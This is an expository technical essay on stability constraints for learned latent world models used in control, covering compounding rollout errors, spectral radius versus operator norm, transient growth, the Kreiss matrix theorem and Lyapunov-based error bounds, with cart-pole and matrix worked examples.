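# Stability constraints on learned latent dynamics and what they guarantee for learned controllers

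## Latent models, rollouts and the purpose of a stability constraint

A latent dynamics model is a learned simulator that works on a compressed description of a system instead of on raw measurements. One neural network turns an observation, such as a camera image or a set of sensor readings, into a short list of numbers, and another predicts how those numbers change when a robot or other agent acts. Controllers use these models to compare actions before trying them on hardware, or to practise at length without it. The predictions drift from the system's real behaviour as they reach further into the future, sometimes without limit. Stability constraints are one family of remedies, which restrict the predicting network so that it cannot amplify small disturbances. They come with proofs about the model, but an engineer mostly wants to know how the real machine will behave under the controller.

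### A cart, a pole and two numbers

The standard small example is balancing a pole hinged on top of a cart, which the controller can push left or right along a track. Four numbers completely describe the system's state: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

Lutkus, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Representations for Control Design with Provable Stability and Safety Guarantees*, compressed those four numbers into two. The network that does the compressing is the encoder, and its output is the latent state, written z. A decoder maps z back to an estimate of the four physical quantities. Between them sits the transition operator, or transition for short. It takes the current latent state and the action a (here the force on the cart) and returns the latent state one step later, in this case 0.02 seconds later:

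z' = f(z, a)

Lutkus and colleagues simulated carts that started near the upright position, pushed them with random forces, and kept only the runs in which the pole stayed above the horizontal for all 16 steps. They then trained the networks together on these runs to make several mismatches small. Encoding a state and applying f should give the same result as running the simulator and encoding the state it reaches. The gap between these two results over a single step is the one-step error. Decoding a prediction should give back the physical state, and encoding and then decoding a state should leave it unchanged.

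Compression matters more when the input comes from a camera. An image of 256 by 256 pixels holds almost 200,000 colour values, most of which have nothing to do with the pole, and a latent model can predict the future without reconstructing any of them. The encoder, the transition and the prediction heads (small networks that read a quantity such as the reward off the latent state) together form a world model. The term has no settled meaning. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) applies it to any compressed model of how the physical world changes, subject to limited computing power. *World Model for Robot Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it more narrowly, for models that predict how the robot's own actions change the future, in a form that helps to choose those actions. Control needs the narrower kind, because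 a model that produces a plausible video of a moving cart but ignores the push is little help in choosing the push.

A rollout is a prediction over many steps. The program encodes one real observation and applies f to the result and a chosen action. It then keeps applying f to the previous output for any number of steps, without using any more observations.

### Three ways to get a controller out of a model

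The most direct way to use a learned model for control is to plan with it. In model predictive control (MPC), the controller tries many candidate action sequences inside the model, scores the predicted outcomes, executes only the start of the best sequence, and plans again from a fresh observation. One baseline planner in *world2vec* (2026) controlled a simulated cart-pole by planning six forces, each held for four model steps, so it looked 24 steps (0.48 seconds) ahead. It used the cross-entropy method, which samples candidate sequences, keeps the best, and samples again around them, with six rounds per plan. Its model had been trained only on one-step predictions. The controller replanned after every executed step and earned 201 of a possible 1,000 points, so constant replanning does not by itself make a good controller.

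Planning at every step also takes computation. The alternative is to train a policy in advance, a network that maps the latent state straight to an action. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, in which a learned dynamics model generates the rollouts, a learned reward model scores them, and the policy is updated without using the real environment. The best-known agents of this kind are the Dreamer series. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presents the third version, in which an actor network chooses actions and a critic network estimates how much reward will follow. Both learn from 16-step latent trajectories predicted by the world model, and the critic's estimate stands in for the reward after step 16. In the real environment, the actor picks each action without any lookahead.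 A single configuration handled more than 150 tasks. The fourth version, presented in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), first learns its world model from videos and actions, then improves the policy in imagination. Its designers chose the training objective for the dynamics partly to prevent errors from accumulating.

The oldest way to get a controller, the linear quadratic regulator (LQR), needs neither sampling nor a policy network. It applies when f is linear, meaning that the next latent state is a fixed matrix times the current one plus another fixed matrix times the action. LQR finds the feedback that minimises the sum over time of squared deviations and squared control effort. This feedback is a gain, a set of fixed weights that turns the latent state into an action. For a cart-pole with two latent numbers and one force, the gain is two weights. Lutkus and colleagues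 trained a nonlinear transition, so they linearised it at the upright position and computed the gain from the resulting matrices.

Koopman models make the whole transition linear by design. The encoder is trained to compute features of the physical state whose dynamics are approximately linear. An exact representation of this kind would allow all linear control tools to be used on a nonlinear system, an advantage that *Koopman operator theory* (2026) emphasises. *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* (Abuduweili and Liu, 2026) uses one linear latent model for both LQR and MPC. With a suitable cost on the final predicted state, the two controllers apply the same feedback near the target, as long as no force or position limit is active.

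These methods rely on f over very different horizons. The planner above needed half a second of prediction, Dreamer needs 16 steps, and LQR minimises a total over an infinite horizon. In every case the result depends on how f behaves when applied repeatedly to its own output.

### Why errors compound

If the first prediction puts the pole a tenth of a degree off, the next prediction starts from that wrong angle. The transition changes the old error and adds a new one, and the prediction after that inherits both. This is the compounding-error problem. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that unless the learned dynamics contract, long rollouts can amplify small one-step errors very quickly.

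The error in a rollout depends heavily on the transition f. As a rough illustration, suppose each step adds one unit of new error. If f also increases the existing error by 10% at each step, the total exceeds 160 units after thirty steps. If f instead shrinks the existing error by 10% at each step, the total never exceeds ten units, however long the rollout. The Lyapunov argument, a standard way of proving stability, makes this bound exact.

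The purpose of a stability constraint is to make f shrink inherited errors by construction, instead of relying on the training data to produce that behaviour. *Koopman Dreamer* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that whether an ordinary neural transition forgets, persists or oscillates is a by-product of training, which makes long rollouts hard to regulate or diagnose. The paper does not claim that such transitions are unstable. It replaces Dreamer's recurrent core with a linear one whose growth rate has a fixed upper limit, and the resulting model beat the original on most of the simulated tasks tested.

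Single-step training adds to the problem, because the predictor receives only latent states that come from real observations, whereas in a rollout it receives its own imperfect predictions. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, tested the effect of including rollouts in training, using learned predictors on top of fixed, pretrained vision networks in simulated robot-arm tasks. With the best of these networks, training on five-step rollouts instead of single steps doubled the horizon over which the model could reliably rank an expert's actions above random ones, from five control steps to ten. Training on rollouts of up to twenty steps gave no further improvement, and with another vision network no amount of rollout training helped.

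The planner searches for the action sequence with the best predicted outcome, so it tends to find places where the model's predictions are too optimistic. This is called model exploitation. It can still happen when the transition is contracting, because contraction does not rule out such errors.

Compounding prediction errors do not explain every failure. Alrasheed and colleagues also replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes no prediction errors. Success with a five-step rollout still fell from 92% to 41% as the target moved from five to twenty steps away. The rollout ended short of the target, and good and bad candidates finished at similar distances from it. A stability constraint helps with this problem only to the extent that it makes longer rollouts usable.

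### Open loop and closed loop

A system runs in open loop when no measurement influences the actions, and in closed loop when the controller acts on what it observes. In open loop, the pole of a cart-pole falls from any tilt, however small, but a fairly simple closed-loop controller can hold it up indefinitely. Control engineers call the upright position an open-loop unstable equilibrium, a balance point from which small deviations grow unless something corrects them.

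Alrasheed and colleagues tested the same planner with and without new observations on sixteen robot-arm tasks, running twenty episodes of each. In the version they call pure imagination, the planner received only the first camera observation and then planned from its own predicted states. It completed the task in 23% of episodes with five-step rollouts and 36% with thirty-step rollouts. With a new observation after every step, its success rates were 30% and 52%. Each new observation removes the error accumulated from earlier predictions, because the next rollout starts from an encoded observation instead of a predicted state. It does not remove the error within a rollout or solve the problem of a target that is out of reach.

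Feedback also creates an ambiguity that matters for every proof in this field, because "closed loop" can mean two things. In the latent loop, the controller acts on a predicted latent state and f produces the next one. In the deployed loop, the controller acts on an encoded measurement and physics produces the next state, which the encoder must then encode again. Mathematicians can analyse the latent loop because they know f, but the robot operates in the deployed loop.

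### From a contracting transition to a safe controller

A transition contracts if any two trajectories under the same actions approach each other exponentially fast. Rollouts of such a model cannot blow up under bounded actions, and it is tempting to go one step further: the transition contracts, so the controller is safe, where "safe" means at least that the pole stays up. Lu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Looped World Models*, offer "provably stable state transitions across arbitrary rollout lengths". That is a claim about the inside of a model, but a reader could easily take it for a claim about what a robot will do. Getting from the one to the other takes four premises:

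1. The transition contracts for every state and action that the controller meets.
2. The one-step error stays small wherever the system goes.
3. A small deviation in the latent state means a small deviation in the real state.
4. The feedback loop on the real system is stable, and not only the model without feedback.

Later sections test them one by one. None is automatic, and satisfying one can make another harder to satisfy.

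Contraction everywhere is hard to guarantee because constraints usually cover only part of the transition. In the model of Lu and colleagues, the guarantee applies to a diagonal matrix that sets how much of the latent state survives each pass, but not to the transformer layers, whose output is added to the result. Li and colleagues acknowledge the same gap in their design. Their upper bound holds only for the linear core, and they warn that it does not prove global stability for the full system with its action terms.

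The one-step error depends heavily on the states used to measure it. Lutkus and colleagues kept no run in which the pole dropped below the horizontal, so a low error on their data doesn't show that the model is accurate below it. Contraction may also increase the error. If two carts are left unpushed, one with its pole exactly upright and the other with its pole a degree off, the difference between them grows in reality. A contracting model has to predict that it shrinks, in effect that the tilted pole rights itself. Timor and colleagues derive a bound on how far a policy's reward inside the model can differ from its reward in reality, and the bound is tighter when the model stretches differences between states less. They add that a representation with this property might also raise the one-step error, in which case the gain could vanish. The bound held in all 525 configurations they tried,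 but at the median it overshot the true gap about 65-fold.

An encoder could escape that conflict by dropping the tilt from the latent state, which would be worse. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (2026) describes this failure, in which a controller drives the latent state to zero while the physical state grows without limit, because the encoder discarded a direction in which the system is unstable. Any latent state with fewer numbers than the physical state, such as the two that Lutkus and colleagues use for a physical state of four, misses some physical changes, and whether that does harm depends on which changes it misses.

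Lutkus and colleagues remark that a formal guarantee on the latent feedback loop is by itself "not immediately useful", since that loop exists only for computation. Abduweili and Liu tested a controller from a standard Koopman model on a cart with two poles. When they tilted the first pole by 0.6 degrees, it recovered in the latent loop but fell in the full physics simulation. *Learning Stabilizing Latent Feedback Controllers via Multi-Step Backward Losses*, from October 2026, still treats it as an open question whether controllers designed on learned latent models can come with a stability guarantee for the true system. A month later, Abduweili and Liu partly answered it with a condition under which stability carries over from the latent loop to the true system near the target.

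## Spectral radius and contractive norm

A linear transition has the form z' = Az + Ba, where A and B are learned matrices, and A alone determines whether the model contracts. Koopman models and LQR use this form. If two rollouts start from slightly different latent states and use the same actions, the action terms cancel in the difference between them. The gap e therefore follows e' = Ae, and after k steps it equals A^k e. An error already present in the latent state thus evolves in the full model exactly as a state does in the system z' = Az.

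### Two ways to measure growth

An eigenvector of A is a nonzero vector v that A only scales, so Av = λv, where the number λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is complex, |λ| is the scaling per step and the angle of λ is the rotation per step. The spectral radius ρ(A) is the largest |λ| over all eigenvalues. The operator norm ‖A‖ is the largest value of |Az|/|z| over all nonzero states z, where |z| is Euclidean length.

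A matrix A with spectral radius below 1 is Schur stable, meaning that every solution of z' = Az converges to zero. This condition doesn't limit how much a solution can grow before it decays. A norm below 1 is stricter because it requires every step to shrink the state. Since |Az| ≤ ‖A‖·|z|, a matrix with norm 0.95 shortens every state by at least 5% at each step. If the norm is above 1, at least one state gets longer on the first step.

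A cap on the norm is also a cap on the radius. A stretches an eigenvector of its largest eigenvalue by exactly ρ(A), and no vector stretches by more than ‖A‖, so ρ(A) ≤ ‖A‖. Trefethen and Embree (2005), in *Spectra and Pseudospectra*, extend this to k steps:

ρ(A)^k ≤ ‖A^k‖ ≤ ‖A‖^k

The k-th root of ‖A^k‖ tends to ρ(A) as k grows, so the spectral radius is the long-run growth rate. The norm is the largest possible growth in one step. A planner works at horizons in between, where the bounds given by the radius and the norm can be very far apart.

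### A stable matrix that amplifies errors 39-fold

Let A = [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]], with each inner bracket a row. A is triangular, so its eigenvalues are its diagonal entries and its spectral radius is 0.9. Its spectral norm is about 10.08. A^k has 0.9^k on the diagonal and 10k·0.9^(k−1) in the upper right corner. The rollout from the latent state (0, 1) is as follows.

| Step | First coordinate | Second coordinate |
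|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 18 | 0.81 |
| 5 | 32.8 | 0.59 |
| 9 | 38.7 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 38.7 | 0.35 |
| 20 | 27.0 | 0.12 |
| 40 | 6.6 | 0.015 |
| 63 | 0.92 | 0.001 |

At each step the first coordinate loses a tenth of its value and gains ten times the second coordinate. The gain is much larger than the loss at first, but it shrinks with the second coordinate, and the two balance between steps 9 and 10. The first coordinate doesn't fall below 1, the size of the original disturbance, until step 63. This temporary rise before the decay is called transient growth.

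The time scale matters for learned controllers because Dreamer's imagined trajectories end at step 16, when the first coordinate is still about 33. If the encoder misplaces the second coordinate by 0.01, the first coordinate is off by 0.33 at the end of the imagined trajectory. Schur stability guarantees that this error eventually decays, but most of the decay happens after the rollout ends.

Transient growth can occur without a conspicuously large entry such as 10. Trefethen and Embree give a 100 × 100 matrix whose nonzero entries all equal 10/19, about 0.53, in two off-diagonal bands. Its spectral radius is below 1 and its norm is at most 20/19, but its powers grow at first by about 5% per step. For matrices of this family, the peak grows exponentially with the dimension. Large transients are therefore possible in latent states with hundreds of coordinates.

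### Why eigenvectors at a small angle cause it

A matrix is normal if AᵀA = AAᵀ, which is equivalent to having a full set of eigenvectors at right angles to one another. For normal matrices the radius and the norm coincide. To see why, split a state z into its components c₁, c₂, … along the orthogonal eigenvectors. One step multiplies each component by its own eigenvalue, and Pythagoras gives the new length:

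|Az|² = |λ₁|²|c₁|² + |λ₂|²|c₂|² + … ≤ ρ(A)²·|z|²

If A is normal, ‖A‖ = ρ(A). Likewise, ‖A^k‖ = ρ(A)^k for every k, so there is no transient growth when the spectral radius is at most 1. Diagonal matrices, symmetric matrices and scaled rotations are all normal, and the rotations allow a normal transition to represent oscillation.

When the eigenvectors are not at right angles, the Pythagorean theorem no longer gives a state's length from its components along them. The effect is easier to follow with the lower right entry of the example changed to 0.8, which gives the matrix two distinct eigenvectors, (1, 0) for the eigenvalue 0.9 and (−100, 1) for 0.8. They lie on lines about half a degree apart. The state (0, 1) is the sum of (100, 0) and (−100, 1), two vectors about a hundred times its length that almost cancel. They decay at different rates, so they stop cancelling as closely. The first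 coordinate after k steps is 100·(0.9^k − 0.8^k), which peaks at about 27 at step 6. The original example is the limiting case in which the two eigenvectors merge into one.

*Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (2026) describes the same mechanism in learned dynamical models. Its main finding is that suppressing the amplification makes long rollouts more accurate without extra computation when the model runs. It also describes a harder case, in which the matrix changes from step to step and the order of the matrices itself causes growth. This problem arises when transitions depend on the state or the action.

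### Small changes to the matrix

Changing the 0 in the lower left corner of the example to 0.002 makes the eigenvalues 0.9 ± √(10 × 0.002), which raises the spectral radius from 0.9 to about 1.04. The state, which previously decayed, now doubles roughly every 17 steps. An entry of 0.001 is enough to bring the radius to exactly 1.

The two matrices are almost impossible to tell apart from one-step predictions, which differ by at most 0.002 times the length of the state. If the encoded real system had the 0.002 entry and training rounded it to zero, the model would be Schur stable with a tiny one-step error, even though the real system was unstable. Two updates of the Adam optimiser at a learning rate of 0.001 can also change an entry by about 0.002, so a spectral radius that passes a check during training may fail it soon afterwards unless the parametrisation enforces the cap.

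The example is so sensitive because of the square root. More generally, when d eigenvectors have merged into one, a perturbation of size t can move the eigenvalues by an amount proportional to t^(1/d), as Trefethen and Embree review. In a chain of 16 coordinates, each feeding the next with weight 1, all the eigenvalues are 0. Putting 10^−16 in the opposite corner moves them out to a circle of radius 0.1. If the matrix is normal, a perturbation of norm t moves no eigenvalue by more than t. The operator norm of any matrix, normal or not, also grows by at most t, because ‖A + E‖ ≤ ‖A‖ + ‖E‖. A transition with norm 0.95 therefore has norm at most 0.952 after a perturbation of norm 0.002.

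### The Kreiss matrix theorem

Transient growth and fragile eigenvalues are closely linked by a theorem that Heinz-Otto Kreiss published in 1962. The theorem concerns the resolvent, the matrix (wI − A)^−1, where w is any complex number and I is the identity. The norm of the resolvent is treated as infinite when w is an eigenvalue of A, and it is large when w is close to being one. Embree (2017), in *Pseudospectra*, makes "close" exact by proving that the norm exceeds 1/ε precisely when some matrix E with norm below ε makes w an eigenvalue of A + E.

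The Kreiss constant K(A) is the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of (|w| − 1)·‖(wI − A)^−1‖ over all w outside the unit circle. For an N × N matrix, the theorem in its modern form states that

K(A) ≤ sup ‖A^k‖ ≤ e·N·K(A)

where the supremum runs over all k ≥ 0 and e is about 2.718. The left half has a short proof. If no power of A has a norm above M, then expanding the resolvent as the series I/w + A/w² + A²/w³ + … bounds its norm by M/(|w| − 1), so K(A) ≤ M. The right half is much harder. Trefethen and Embree count nine steps of improvement, from a factor that grew faster than exponentially with N in the original proof to the present eN, which Marc Spijker reached in 1991. They also show that the linear dependence on N and the constant e are the best possible.

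In the running example the Kreiss constant is about 25, attained at w = 1.1, so the theorem puts the peak of ‖A^k‖ between 25 and 136. The true value is 38.7. For a 512-dimensional latent state, the upper bound is nearly 1,400 times the lower one, so the theorem gives only a rough estimate of transient growth. For one fixed matrix, an engineer can compute ‖A^k‖ directly up to the planning horizon.

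The theorem's more useful implication is that if a change of size ε can raise the radius to 1 + δ, some power of the original matrix must have a norm of at least δ/ε. The perturbation of 0.002 raised the radius to 1.041, so the original matrix must have a transient of at least 20. Trefethen (2005) applies the same argument to a 50 × 50 test matrix. Perturbations of size 0.0001 raise its radius to 1.0417, so its powers must reach a norm of at least 417.

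*SALSA-RL* (2025), a reinforcement-learning framework that models the evolution of an agent's actions as a locally linear system, already includes this check. It first tests the local spectral radius, then applies a Kreiss-constant analysis wherever the matrix is stable but non-normal, because a trajectory can start in a region with radius below 1 and still lead to unstable behaviour. The paper presents the result as a qualitative picture of local behaviour, not a proof of global stability.

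### Every Schur stable matrix contracts in some norm

So far the length of a state has been Euclidean, but nothing about a learned latent space makes that the natural choice. Any invertible matrix S defines a weighted length |Sz|, and the matching operator norm of A is ‖SAS^−1‖. This is the same as using Euclidean length in new latent coordinates y = Sz, where the transition matrix becomes SAS^−1. The change of coordinates preserves the eigenvalues, and therefore the spectral radius, but it can change the norm.

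A matrix is Schur stable if and only if its norm is below 1 in some weighted length. If SAS^−1 has norm below 1, then its spectral radius is also below 1, and A has the same spectral radius. For the converse, suppose ρ(A) < 1 and pick any γ between ρ(A) and 1.

1. Define P as the infinite sum of γ^(−2k)·(A^k)ᵀA^k over k = 0, 1, 2, … The sum converges because ‖A^k‖ eventually shrinks faster than γ^k. Its k = 0 term is the identity, so zᵀPz ≥ |z|².
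2. Multiplying P by Aᵀ on the left and A on the right shifts every term along by one place, which gives AᵀPA = γ²(P − I).
3. Hence (Az)ᵀP(Az) = γ²(zᵀPz − |z|²), which is less than γ²·zᵀPz for every nonzero z.
4. Let S be the square root of P, so that |Sz|² = zᵀPz. Step 3 then reads |SAz| < γ|Sz|, and therefore ‖SAS^−1‖ < γ.

Because γ can be arbitrarily close to ρ(A), so can a weighted norm of A. *A networked small-gain theorem based on discrete-time diagonal stability* (2024) derives the same equivalence from the condition that P − AᵀPA is positive definite, which makes zᵀPz a Lyapunov function. Fan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Stable Koopman Embeddings for Identification and Control*, use such a P to measure distances between physical states through the encoder. They prove that the physical system is contracting if the linear latent model reproduces the system's dynamics exactly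 at every state and the encoder's derivative has full rank and stays bounded. A learned model reproduces the dynamics only approximately.

### The price of the rescaling

The example doesn't need an infinite sum, because it is enough to multiply the second coordinate by 1000, using S = diag(1, 1000). This divides the upper right entry by 1000, so the transition matrix becomes [[0.9, 0.01], [0, 0.9]], with a norm of about 0.905. In these coordinates, the transition that amplified a disturbance 39-fold shrinks every state by more than 9% at each step.

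Changing coordinates does not change the rollout. In the new coordinates the starting state (0, 1) becomes (0, 1000), and ten steps later the state is about (39, 349). The weighted length has fallen from 1,000 to 351, although the first coordinate has still risen from 0 to 39. The contraction applies to this weighted length, in which the second coordinate counts a thousand times as much as the first.

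The condition number of S, defined as κ(S) = ‖S‖·‖S^−1‖, measures this distortion, and here it is 1,000. Translating the guarantee back to the original coordinates costs exactly this factor:

‖A^k‖ ≤ κ(S)·‖SAS^−1‖^k

In the example, the bound is 1000 × 0.905^k. At step 10 it allows an amplification of nearly 370, while the true value is 38.7. It drops below 1 at step 70, not far from the true step of 63. Rescaling by 100 instead gives a norm of 0.951, so the bound starts ten times lower but decays more slowly and drops below 1 only at step 93. Diagonal rescalings of this kind make the norm less than 1 for any factor above 52.6. No change of coordinates with a condition number under 38.7 can make the norm less than 1, because the bound at step 10 would then be lower than the true amplification.

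The distortion also explains the fragility. In the new coordinates, the lower left entry of 0.002 becomes 2, so a change that looked negligible is large in the norm that certified the contraction. One-step errors in the second coordinate grow by the same factor of 1,000. In larger matrices, the distortion can make the new coordinates unusable. Trefethen and Embree consider the coordinates that diagonalize one tridiagonal matrix, which would make its norm equal its radius, and compute a condition number of about 2 × 10^7 in dimension 25 and 6 × 10^14 in dimension 50. Single-precision arithmetic, the usual choice for training neural networks, carries about seven significant digits.

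A claim that a latent transition is contractive is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the coordinates and their condition number. In a world model, the encoder determines the coordinates, and training it jointly with the transition can produce such a rescaling by itself.

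## The Lyapunov argument for bounded rollouts

Squaring the weighted length |Sz| gives the function V(z) = zᵀPz, where P = SᵀS. V is a Lyapunov function if it is positive for every nonzero state and decreases along every trajectory. If V shrinks by at least a fixed fraction at each step, the state converges to zero, much as a system with friction loses energy and comes to rest. A single matrix inequality is enough to check this for all trajectories, without simulation.

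### Decay from a single inequality

Suppose a linear transition z' = Az has no actions, and some positive definite matrix P (one with zᵀPz > 0 for every nonzero z) makes Q = P − AᵀPA positive definite too. Then V(z) = zᵀPz decreases by zᵀQz at each step, so V(z') = V(z) − zᵀQz.

1. One step changes V to V(Az) = zᵀAᵀPAz = V(z) − zᵀQz, so the step drains exactly zᵀQz.
2. Let q be the smallest eigenvalue of Q and p the largest eigenvalue of P. Then zᵀQz ≥ q|z|² and V(z) ≤ p|z|², so the step drains at least the fraction q/p of V.
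3. After k steps, V is at most (1 − q/p)^k times its starting value, which tends to zero.
4. V(z) is at least the smallest eigenvalue of P times |z|², so z tends to zero as well. This holds from every start, so A is Schur stable.

The converse also holds. For a Schur stable A, the sum that defined the weighted length in the previous section works here too, with γ = 1 and any positive definite Q in place of the identity:

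P = Q + AᵀQA + (A²)ᵀQA² + …

Shifting the terms as before gives AᵀPA = P − Q, as required. The inequality therefore has a solution exactly when A is Schur stable. *Linear quadratic Lyapunov theory* (2019), a lecture from Stanford's control course EE363, describes V as a cost-to-go, meaning that V(z) is the sum of zᵀQz over the whole trajectory that starts at z.

κ without an argument denotes ‖SAS^−1‖, the largest factor by which one step can multiply the weighted length √V. It is unrelated to the condition number κ(S). Steps 1 and 2 show that κ is at most √(1 − q/p), which is below 1.

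Every valid P proves stability, but some give a far better κ than others. The running example A = [[0.9, 10], [0, 0.9]] has a spectral radius of 0.9. Setting Q = I gives a κ of about 0.99998, which certifies almost no decay per step. Setting P = diag(1, 1000000), which is the earlier rescaling by 1000, gives the positive definite matrix Q = [[0.19, −9], [−9, 189900]] and a κ of 0.905.

### An error at every step

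A rollout also picks up a new error at each step. Let z be the latent state that the encoder produces from the real system, and ẑ the model's rollout under the same actions. The real sequence satisfies z' = Az + Ba + r, where r is the one-step error, and the rollout satisfies ẑ' = Aẑ + Ba. Subtracting them gives a gap of A(ẑ − z) − r. If e is the weighted length of the gap and no one-step error has weighted length above ε, then

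e' ≤ κe + ε

The first equation only defines r and does not assume a true law of motion in the latent space. Such a law may not exist, because two physical states with different futures can share one latent state. *Beyond a single latent space* (2026) makes the same point about its version of the bound.

Applying the recursion k times gives

e_k ≤ κ^k·e_0 + ε·(1 + κ + … + κ^(k−1))

For κ other than 1, the sum is (1 − κ^k)/(1 − κ), and for κ = 1 it is k. When κ is below 1, the bound approaches ε/(1 − κ) as k grows, the error at which contraction removes as much per step as the model adds. The table shows the accumulated error for ε = 0.01 and no initial error (e_0 = 0).

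| κ | After 16 steps | After 64 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.881 | 0.073 | 0.084 | 0.084 |
| 0.95 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.64 | none |
| 1.05 | 0.24 | 4.3 | none |

Raising κ from 0.95 to 1.05 doubles the error at 16 steps, the length of Dreamer's imagined trajectories, and multiplies it by more than 22 at 64 steps. A cap on κ therefore matters much more for a planner with a long horizon than for one that replans after a few steps.

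These worst cases can occur. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) shows that a one-dimensional linear model with a constant bias meets the bound exactly, because its errors all have the same sign. Independent random errors with mean zero partly cancel. With a standard deviation of 0.01 per step and κ = 1, the typical error after 64 steps is 0.08 instead of 0.64.

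The spectral radius can replace κ in the bound for normal matrices, but not in general. In the running example, this substitution predicts a limit of 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, but a steady one-step error of 0.01 in the second coordinate eventually produces an error of 10 in the first. The valid bound uses κ = 0.905 and measures ε in the weighted length, where the same one-step error is 10, so the bound is about 105. With the P that comes from Q = I, the bound is about 50,000.

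### Which one-step error counts

The recursion also works for nonlinear transitions if κ is a Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the transition can stretch the distance between two latent states under the same action. If the action multiplies the state, κ gains an extra term. Asadi and colleagues prove the bound once with the Lipschitz constant of the model and once with that of the real system, so it holds with the smaller of the two. They assume the same one-step accuracy at every state, so their analysis doesn't show a practical difference between the two proofs.

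- If κ belongs to the model, ε is the model's error at real states.
- If κ belongs to the real system, ε is the model's error at the states that the rollout itself visits.

*Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) takes the second route, so it requires the error bound to cover the states and actions in its rollouts. Engineers rarely have error measurements for these, because one-step training evaluates the model only on true states. *Stable by Construction* (Liao, Guilleminot and Tarokh, 2026), which studies learned simulators of fluid flow, notes that small errors can carry a rollout away from anything in the training data.

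This argument supports constraining the transition. If the model contracts everywhere, a small one-step error along real trajectories is enough to bound the rollout error, however wrong the model is at the states its rollouts reach. But the error must be small at every step, and the training loss is only an average. It must also be small on the trajectories that the controller's own actions produce, and a planner may choose action sequences unlike those in the data.

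Tobenkin, Manchester and colleagues (2010), in *Convex Optimization In Identification Of Stable Non-Linear State Space Models*, turned the Lyapunov argument into a training objective. They warn that fitting one-step predictions often yields unstable models, particularly when the true system is outside the model class. For each recorded step, their method considers every deviation the model might have accumulated by then and finds the largest possible value of the squared output error plus the increase in a quadratic function of the deviation, which plays the role of V. Adding these values over a recording cancels the increases except at the two ends and gives an upper bound on the squared error of the full simulation. The optimiser can therefore reduce a bound on rollout error without running any rollouts. For noise-free data from a stable linear system with sufficiently varied inputs, the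 method recovers the system exactly.

Policy training tolerates a κ slightly above 1 because it discounts later rewards. For a fixed policy and a reward that changes by at most one unit per unit of distance, Asadi and colleagues bound the error in the total discounted reward. The bound is finite whenever κ times the discount factor is below 1. With a discount factor of 0.95, the bound is 195 times the one-step error at κ = 0.95, 380 times at κ = 1 and 7,600 times at κ = 1.05.

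### Input-to-state stability

The one-step error entered the recursion as a disturbance, and nothing in the proof depended on where it came from. Control theorists have a general name for the property. A system is input-to-state stable if, for every start and every disturbance sequence,

|z_k| ≤ β(|z_0|, k) + g(D)

Here D is the size of the largest disturbance so far. The function β grows with the size of the initial state and falls to zero as k increases, and g is an increasing function with g(0) = 0. *Enhancing AI System Resiliency* (2025) applies this definition to a type of recurrent network and credits the definition to Sontag (1990) and to Jiang and Wang (2001).

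For a Schur stable linear transition, the recursion gives the functions β = C·κ^k·|z_0| and g = C·D/(1 − κ), where C is the condition number of S. The factor C comes from converting the weighted length back into the ordinary one. Nonlinear systems have a counterpart to the matrix inequality. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) recalls that a discrete-time system is input-to-state stable exactly when it has a Lyapunov function that decreases up to a term that depends on the disturbance.

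### Bounded, forgetful and accurate

The same inequality yields three results about rollouts that are easy to run together.

*Boundedness* means that the latent state z never leaves some fixed region. We can prove it by treating the action term Ba as the disturbance. If the actions are bounded, then so is z, whatever the real system does.

*Forgetting* is contraction, meaning that the gap between two rollouts with different starts and the same actions shrinks by a factor κ per step. For a linear transition, forgetting and input-to-state stability are both equivalent to a spectral radius below 1. For nonlinear transitions, forgetting is the stronger property, and the literature calls it incremental input-to-state stability. According to *An incremental input-to-state stability condition* (2022), the inputs alone then determine where the trajectories end up.

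*Accuracy* means that the rollout stays near the encoded real trajectory. Unlike the other two, it involves the real system and needs ε.

A stable latent model can be inaccurate. The transition z' = 0 has spectral radius and norm 0, satisfies the Lyapunov inequality with P = I, and forgets its initial state in one step, but it predicts zero whatever the true latent state is. The error bound still holds with κ = 0, but ε is now the size of the latent state itself, so the bound guarantees only that the error is no larger than the state. Only the prediction loss rules out this model, since it satisfies every stability constraint.

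Squashing the state also keeps rollouts bounded. Many recurrent networks pass each coordinate through tanh, which keeps it between −1 and 1. But the effect of the starting state doesn't necessarily fade. Under the transition z' = tanh(2z), starts at 0.01 and −0.01 reach about 0.96 and −0.96 after ten steps, so a difference of 0.02 grows nearly a hundredfold. The gated recurrent unit (GRU), which is at the core of Dreamer, keeps its state within fixed limits in a similar way. *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks* (2020) still has to derive extra conditions on the weights for both forms of input-to-state stability. Engineers can check these conditions after training or enforce them during it.

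Li and colleagues pass the output of their linear core through a scaled tanh. They state that this prevents numerical divergence but doesn't guarantee accurate long predictions. They trained six versions of the model for a simulated drone with laser range sensors, each with a different cap on the core's growth rate, and ran rollouts of 64 steps. The version that learned a spectral radius of 1.026 stayed finite, but its mean squared latent error was about 160 times that of the version with radius 0.849. Tanh is almost the identity near zero, so it doesn't stop small errors from growing until they are comparable to the range of the state.

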